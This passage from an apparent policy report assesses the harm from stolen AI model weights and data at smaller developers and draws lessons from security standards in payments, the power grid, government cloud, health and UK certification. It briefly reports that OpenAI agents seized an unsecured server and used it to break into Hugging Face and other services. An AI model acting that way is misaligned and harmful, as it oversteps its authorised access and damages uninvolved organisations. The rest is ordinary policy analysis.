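The estimated losses for all three general models are below the roughly $12 million at which advanced security starts to pay for itself, based on defence contractors' costs. These estimates are probably too high, because many business customers would not risk using stolen software. But the four-month lag is an average for general ability, and the lag for a particular task may be much longer.

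Many companies already find free models good enough. Nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies plan to use more cheap open-weight models over the next year, according to a Capgemini survey reported in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. The bank Revolut said its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. Criminals can download the same models and run them without a developer's restrictions, so a stolen model of similar ability adds little to what they can already do.

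A rival developer may be able to use distillation instead of stealing the weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract abilities from its Claude models, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).

### Ord's argument about running costs

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a different reason to expect stolen weights to lose value. A developer can get better answers by spending more on training or by using more computing power for each answer. Ord considers a scenario in which training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while computing per answer grows 100-fold. A thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says was falling by a factor of about four each year as chips and methods improved. The thief would still have to pay for the extra computing, which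 would cost much more than training did if the model were used as widely as leading models are.

The argument depends on how much the thief wants to use the model. Suppose a model cost $10 million to train and half a cent per thousand tokens to run. If running the stolen copy takes 100 times as much computing, a thousand tokens cost 50 cents. A company that generates a trillion tokens would pay $500 million, 50 times what it saved by stealing the weights. A criminal who needs only a billion tokens would pay $500,000 and still save most of the cost of training such a model.

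Someone who steals model weights could run them on hacked cloud accounts instead of paying for computing. Krebs on Security (2024) describes criminals who used stolen cloud credentials to run and resell sexual chatbots, some of which involved child sexual exploitation. The owners of the hacked accounts were liable for the bills. These criminals didn't need stolen weights because they used models that the cloud company already offered.

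Ord's conclusion also holds only if most of the extra computing happens after training. A developer can instead let a model work on a problem for a long time, then train a new model to reach similar answers quickly. The developer pays for the long calculations once, and the new weights contain the results, so a thief who copies the weights gets the benefit without paying for the work. Ord considers the effects of this kind of scaling more ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues report progress both from refining models after initial training and from letting them compute more before answering, so neither of Ord's scenarios fully describes recent development.

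Smaller developers have particular reason to doubt that running costs will deter thieves, because small models are often cheap to run. One user in *Might consider attribution*, the discussion of the Mistral leak, claimed to be running the model on a rented server for $30 a month, with short requests taking less than a minute. The repository in Anlatan's complaint had "lowvram" in its name, a common label for software that runs on graphics cards with little memory. Neither model needed a data centre, so the cost of running them would have done little to deter a thief.

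### When stolen weights matter more

Stable Diffusion was already free when NovelAI's model leaked, but people still copied and shared NovelAI's version because it was better at drawing anime. This suggests that a free model is not always a good substitute. A firm that has spent years adapting an open model for one task could lose most of its advantage within a day of a leak.

The harm to outsiders depends on what the stolen model is good at. Stealing an anime generator mostly hurts its developer, but stealing a model that is unusually good at designing proteins or finding software flaws could hurt other people much more than it hurts the developer. The best free model could be months behind the stolen one on general tests but years behind on that task.

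Unreleased models are also more valuable to thieves. If a developer has a model three months ahead of anything on the market, a thief could have about seven months before a free model caught up. A thief could also start misusing the model before the developer had finished testing it or warned anyone what it could do.

For most smaller developers, the loss from stolen weights is probably modest and temporary. It could be large for the minority with specialised or unusually capable models. A firm's size is a poor guide to which group it belongs to.

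### What a thief can do with training data

The four-month lag is a poor guide to the value of training data. As Cybernews notes, developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data secret, so a company that loses a private dataset can't assume that a free equivalent will soon make the theft irrelevant.

A thief gains little from copying a dataset of music that anyone can already stream, and Suno's greatest risk may be legal. The company admitted in a 2024 court filing that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings, and it argues that this was fair use under copyright law. Leaked code that describes the collection in detail could help people challenging that defence, though it would matter much less if the court already has the same information.

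Private examples written or graded by experts are more valuable to a competitor. Suppose a developer has paid $5 million for 50,000 graded answers to medical questions. A rival that stole them could train on them immediately and might keep benefiting through several generations of models. The developer would still have the data, but would no longer be the only company that could use it.

Theft of personal records can cause the most lasting harm, because a patient can't replace a medical history the way Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials. If a dataset covered 200,000 patients and a theft cost each of them an average of $50 in fraud and wasted time, the total would be $10 million, and better free models would not reduce it. The developer would pay only part of that unless patients could prove where the thief got their records.

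A developer that trains only on a public collection of web pages loses little if its training data is stolen. But for a firm with patients' records and an ordinary general-purpose model, protecting the data is probably more urgent than protecting the weights. Many of the security measures in RAND's framework would help protect both.

### From a small firm to its partners

A small company may also hold credentials for another company's systems. An earlier breach at Hugging Face, in 2024, affected Spaces, its service for sharing AI applications. Gülen (2024), in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*, reports that the company suspected intruders had reached some of the "secrets" stored there, such as the tokens an application uses to log in to other services. A thief could try these tokens on those services. Hugging Face revoked the exposed tokens and notified the affected members.

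In July 2026, OpenAI agents took over an unsecured server that a customer of Modal, the AI infrastructure company, had left open to the internet, and used it as a base for breaking into Hugging Face. Hugging Face has clarified that Modal's own systems were not compromised. OpenAI said its agents had entered four accounts on four public services in total. The owner of the server may have had little reason to secure it and nothing worth stealing, but much of the harm fell on Hugging Face.

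Mercor, which supplies people to write and grade training data for AI companies, had a breach in 2026. Contractors like this are attractive targets because one may work for several laboratories. The instructions they give graders can reveal what a laboratory wants its next model to do, and their files may include the graders' personal details. A large laboratory with excellent security could lose this information without anyone entering its network.

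A small developer's model can also leak through its partners. Mistral's leak came from a customer that had a copy of the file, so better security on Mistral's own servers would not have prevented it. Mistral could have kept the model on its own servers and let the customer send questions to it. But some customers want to run a model themselves, and a start-up may have to agree to win the contract.

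These routes strengthen the argument for outside help with small firms' security. A large laboratory might sensibly pay for a supplier's security tests even if the supplier had little of its own to protect. The laboratory could also reduce the risk by sharing fewer files with suppliers and issuing them credentials that expire quickly, which might cost less than securing each supplier.

### Evidence that would decide between the two cases

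For stolen weights, the most useful test would compare the stolen model with the best open-weight model on the tasks customers use it for. An investigator should do this as soon as possible after the theft, because open-weight models keep improving. If the open-weight model did nearly as well, the thief gained little. If it failed at an important task that the stolen model could do, the average lag for open-weight models would be irrelevant. It would also help to compare the number of customers a developer lost after a leak with the number lost by similar developers that had not been breached.

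Data on what thieves spend on computing, and who pays for it, would help test Ord's argument. If most stolen models ran on cheap servers or hacked accounts, running costs would be a weak defence. If thieves abandoned large models because they couldn't afford to use them properly, Ord's argument would look much stronger.

Judging the harm from stolen data would take longer, because researchers would need to follow the people in a stolen dataset for several years and compare their rate of fraud with that of similar people outside it. Even a basic count of the smaller developers that hold personal or contractually protected records would narrow the range of estimates.

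Incident reports that include where each attacker first got in could show how often attackers reach a large laboratory through a smaller partner. California's SB 53 won't produce this information in most cases, because it rarely requires developers to report stolen weights.

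## What common standards and shared services achieved in other industries

A breach at a data contractor can reveal a large laboratory's plans, and a careless customer can leak a start-up's model. Banks and electric utilities had similar trouble with their partners long before AI developers did, and adopted common security rules. Mitch and colleagues found that industries wrote such rules partly because one "weak link" could endanger every firm connected to it.

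The case studies cover payment cards, the power grid, cloud services and health records. They include many examples of firms that did not follow the rules. Public data on how secure the firms became was too limited to show which approach gives the best security. The cases are therefore better evidence of how common rules fail than of how much protection those rules add.

### Payment cards

The major card brands, including Visa and Mastercard, formed a council that writes a security standard for every business that handles card details. A shop has to show its bank that it meets the standard in order to keep the account it uses to take card payments. The council can therefore put pressure on small firms without the backing of a law.

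Shops with more than 6 million card transactions a year need an on-site audit, and some with more than 1 million do too. Smaller shops fill in a questionnaire and pay a company to scan their website from outside every quarter.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested these scans in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* by building a fake online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. They ordered scans from six companies, repaired only what each company required, and counted the flaws that remained when that company certified the shop. They kept the companies anonymous because some scanning companies' terms forbid publishing test results.

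| Scanner | Price per year | Approved by the card council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | $236 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | $804 | No | 7 | 25 |

Even the best scanner certified the shop while it still had seven flaws that the standard requires merchants to fix. Of these, all six scanners missed one that let an attacker type database commands into the customer login form and another that sent login details over an unencrypted connection. Price was a poor guide to quality, since the $250 scanner left fewer flaws than the $2,995 one. A merchant who only wants the certificate also has a reason to choose a lenient scanner.

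Rahaman and colleagues then ran a lighter scan of 1,203 real online shops and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from compliant status. Shops outside the scheme might have been even worse, but the scan had no such comparison group, so it doesn't prove that the standard is useless. The experiment also covered only four of the 97 scanning companies that the council had approved by April 2019, and the quality of scans may have changed since.

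For AI developers, the most worrying flaws are the six that no outside scan could detect. These were flaws in how the shop stored data, such as keeping customers' card security codes or saving passwords as plain text. Small merchants only answer questions about these practices. Protecting model weights is also largely a storage problem. An outside scan can find a server that Alder has left open to the internet, but it can't show how many employees can copy the weights.

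An on-site audit could check this, and it would be more practical for AI developers than for shops because there are far fewer of them. It still would not guarantee protection against a capable attacker. The retailer Target, which was classed as compliant, lost data on 40 million cards in 2013 because of poor practices inside its own network.

The banks' role would be harder to copy. Cloud hosts could refuse to rent machines to developers without a certificate, but a host that did this alone would lose customers to its rivals. The card brands avoided this problem by agreeing on one standard.

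### The power grid

In 1965 a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. A government investigation recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the industry set up a body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to oversee them. NERC could not legally force companies to comply, and some did not fully follow its standards.

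NERC itself asked Congress for stronger powers. After the grid's largest blackout, in 2003, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which let NERC penalise companies that broke the rules. The industry still writes the standards, but a federal regulator approves and enforces them. The change from voluntary to mandatory rules took 40 years and came only after at least two enormous blackouts.

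Utilities had a strong reason to want a binding rule, since one company's failure could cut off its neighbours' customers. AI developers depend on each other much less. If a thief steals one developer's weights, its rivals' servers keep running, and the rivals may even benefit. Weight theft can also go unnoticed, unlike a blackout, so a voluntary AI standard could fail for years without producing the public pressure that changed the rules for electricity.

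Legal force doesn't guarantee a good standard either. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 review that found the grid's cybersecurity standards did not cover all the best practices recommended by a leading standards organisation. They also describe a federal programme for chemical plants whose cybersecurity guidance went more than a decade without an update. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023. Ten-year-old guidance would be even less useful to an AI developer, because it would predate most of the systems the developer needs to protect.

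### Cloud services for the US government

Federal agencies must use cloud services approved through FedRAMP. Mitch and colleagues write that delays in approving new services led some agencies to use unapproved ones. They cite GAO, but GAO gives a different reason.

Officials at the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they used some unapproved services to meet specific needs, and others because they had adopted them before FedRAMP existed. GAO also blamed the White House budget office for failing to monitor whether agencies followed the rule. Agencies and providers complained about slow responses during the approval process, but GAO lists this as a separate problem. Delays may have contributed to the use of unapproved services, but weak monitoring is the better-documented cause.

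In a 2019 report, GAO found that 15 of 24 major agencies did not always use FedRAMP and together used 247 unapproved services. In late 2022, nine agencies reported using such services, including the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP. The fall from 15 to nine is only a rough sign of progress, because the later count left out the Department of Defense, and the budget office had not made sure that agencies' reports were complete.

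FedRAMP let agencies reuse each other's work. By April 2023 it had 300 approved services, and the 24 agencies had used these approvals 1,478 times, up from 926 in July 2019. Each service was used about five times on average, so a provider can often win several government customers with one main assessment. These figures don't measure whether approved services suffer fewer breaches.

Reusable security assessments would help small AI developers as much as they help small cloud providers. Alder could show one assessment to ten hospitals instead of answering ten questionnaires. But competition makes AI customers impatient, and a model can lose its lead within months. If approval takes longer than that, a hospital may use the unapproved model anyway, especially if nobody checks.

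### Health records and defence contracts

HIPAA, the American law that protects patients' records, covers more than a million healthcare providers, insurers and other organisations. The number of staff who investigate violations fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, even though reported incidents and complaints rose substantially. At one point there were 60 investigators, roughly one for every 17,000 organisations. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found that the department's audits were too narrow to properly assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

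In the law's early years, the department relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Smaller providers had particular trouble with the required risk assessments because they had little in-house expertise. The department has since published templates and interactive tools for them.

The Department of Defense also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, until audits in 2019 found that some did not require a second proof of identity at login, managed known software flaws badly, or protected sensitive information poorly. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win contracts. These two cases are the clearest evidence against letting AI developers certify themselves. SAFE-AI, the strictest of RAND's proposed schemes, would allow self-certification for its lowest tier.

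The shortage of investigators would be easier to avoid in AI. The experts who drafted Europe's code for advanced models expected it to cover about 5 to 15 providers, so 60 investigators would be at least four per provider. Hiring people who understand AI clusters would be harder, because the developers want to hire them too.

Health regulators also rely heavily on complaints and breach reports to decide whom to investigate. This would work poorly for model weights, because there are no patients to complain about a theft and the developer may never notice it. An AI regulator would have to inspect developers before there was any sign of a problem.

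### Britain's Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme for organisations of any size. It requires five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control over user accounts, defences against malicious software, and prompt updates. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews its answers. At the higher level, called Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's systems.

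Take-up is low. The Record reported that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, out of more than 5 million eligible. That is about 0.6% after nearly ten years.

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites a finding that organisations with Cyber Essentials certification made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The minister's speech in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* put the difference at 92%, and a later government press release cited the same figure as "proving it works".

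A lower claim rate among certified organisations does not prove that certification prevents claims, because careful firms may be more likely to get certified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 uncertified organisations make a claim each year and only 4 of every 1,000 certified ones do, which is 80% fewer. If the certified organisations were careful enough that only 10 per 1,000 would have claimed without the scheme, then it prevented 6 claims per 1,000 rather than the full difference of 16.

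Pye Tait's survey of 606 current and former users and 516 organisations that had never been certified shows signs of this kind of self-selection. Users rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the other organisations. Users also thought they would very likely have adopted the protections without the scheme. But the scheme itself may have raised their concern, and Pye Tait warns that users may be overconfident about what they would have done.

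Not all of them got certified entirely by choice, since 35% of users first did so mainly because government contracts required it. A better test of the scheme would compare these firms' claims with those of similar firms that sell only to private customers. The difference would probably be smaller than 80%, but it would be more convincing.

The evidence that certification protects a firm's partners is weaker. The minister said that organisations that require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents involving those suppliers. In Pye Tait's survey, only 8% of users had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risks, and 57% said it was too hard to tell.

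There is better evidence that the protections work when an organisation applies them. An earlier study cited by Pye Tait found that they dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. Organisations with more demanding certificates don't always have these basics in place. Pye Tait surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, an international security certificate, but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials requirements.

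This finding applies well to small AI developers and the contractors who label their data, since they use the same ordinary laptops and cloud accounts as other businesses. A large laboratory could reasonably require this kind of certificate from every contractor. But Pye Tait notes that the scheme does not address advanced, targeted attacks, so it would do little to stop a state agency intent on stealing a particular model.

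### Free scanning and shared warnings

CISA scans organisations' internet-facing systems for free and reports the weaknesses it finds. Enrolment grew by nearly 69% between April 2022 and June 2023, with more than 5,900 organisations taking part, according to a CISA post quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CISA evaluates impact of CPGs in mitigating cyber risks for organizations*. New participants reduced their exposure to vulnerabilities by an average of 20% in the first three months. CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services* advertises a typical reduction of 40% in "risk and exposure" within a year, but does not explain how CISA measured it.

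Both figures compare participants with their own earlier results, not with similar organisations that didn't enrol. Enrolment is voluntary, and some organisations probably sign up because they have just decided to improve their security. They might have fixed many of the same weaknesses without CISA. The 20% figure is still more useful than a survey of how secure people feel, because it measures a change in the organisations' systems.

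A free scan would be worthwhile for Alder because it could catch mistakes like DeepSeek's open database or the unsecured server that OpenAI's agents used to attack Hugging Face. Competition is no obstacle, since each developer receives its own results and doesn't have to show them to rivals. But as in the card industry, an outside scan would not detect a dishonest employee, and a state agency may know of flaws that the scanner doesn't look for.

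The value of shared warnings is harder to measure. The Center for Internet Security (2026) runs an ISAC for American state and local governments. Its announcement of the pilot with OpenAI describes the ISAC as a trusted network for preventing and responding to attacks, but gives no figures for membership or for how often members are breached. The pilot could produce useful evidence if it also tracks similar organisations that don't take part.

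Comparing an ISAC's members with non-members would be misleading, because an organisation with someone to read the warnings is more likely to join. A better test would offer membership to a random half of the applicants in the first year and compare how quickly each half fixes newly announced flaws. The planned ISAC for AI may have too few members for this. That ISAC would also depend on rivals reporting their own failures, whereas local governments can report theirs without worrying about losing customers to each other.

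The free security tests and advice available to small American defence contractors raise the same question of self-selection. The most useful figures would be how many contractors use these services, and how often they later pass an outside assessment compared with similar contractors that got no help. The Pentagon's new assessments should make that comparison possible. The results would be particularly relevant to AI developers because foreign states target both groups.

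### When customers share a supplier

A drawback of shared services is that the companies using them can miss the same flaws. Among the card scanners, Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's infrastructure and produced identical results, although the two companies charged very different prices. Both missed the same 12 of the 29 flaws and certified the fake shop with 18 flaws left. A merchant who bought both scans as a precaution would have paid $3,490 a year and learned nothing from the second one.

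Adding Scanner 2, the best performer, would have reduced the number of missed flaws from 12 to 8, but no further, because Scanners 1 and 4 had also missed every flaw that Scanner 2 missed. Using a second supplier helps, but less than one might expect if suppliers miss the same flaws.

The experiment used a fake shop, so no customers were harmed. But a criminal who learned which flaws a popular scanner misses could look for them at every business that relies on it. The same could happen to AI developers that share a monitoring service, auditor or cloud host. There are so few developers that one service could end up protecting a large share of them.

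Developers can reduce this danger by testing a service before they rely on it. Rahaman and colleagues spent only $1,198 on scans, helped by two free trials, and published the code for their fake shop so that others could repeat the test. A group of small AI developers could build a dummy cluster with planted flaws and a worthless weights file, then see what each auditor or monitoring company found. This would cost much more than $1,198, because the group would have to rent AI chips and some auditors would need to visit. But the developers could split the bill, and they would all learn which suppliers to avoid.
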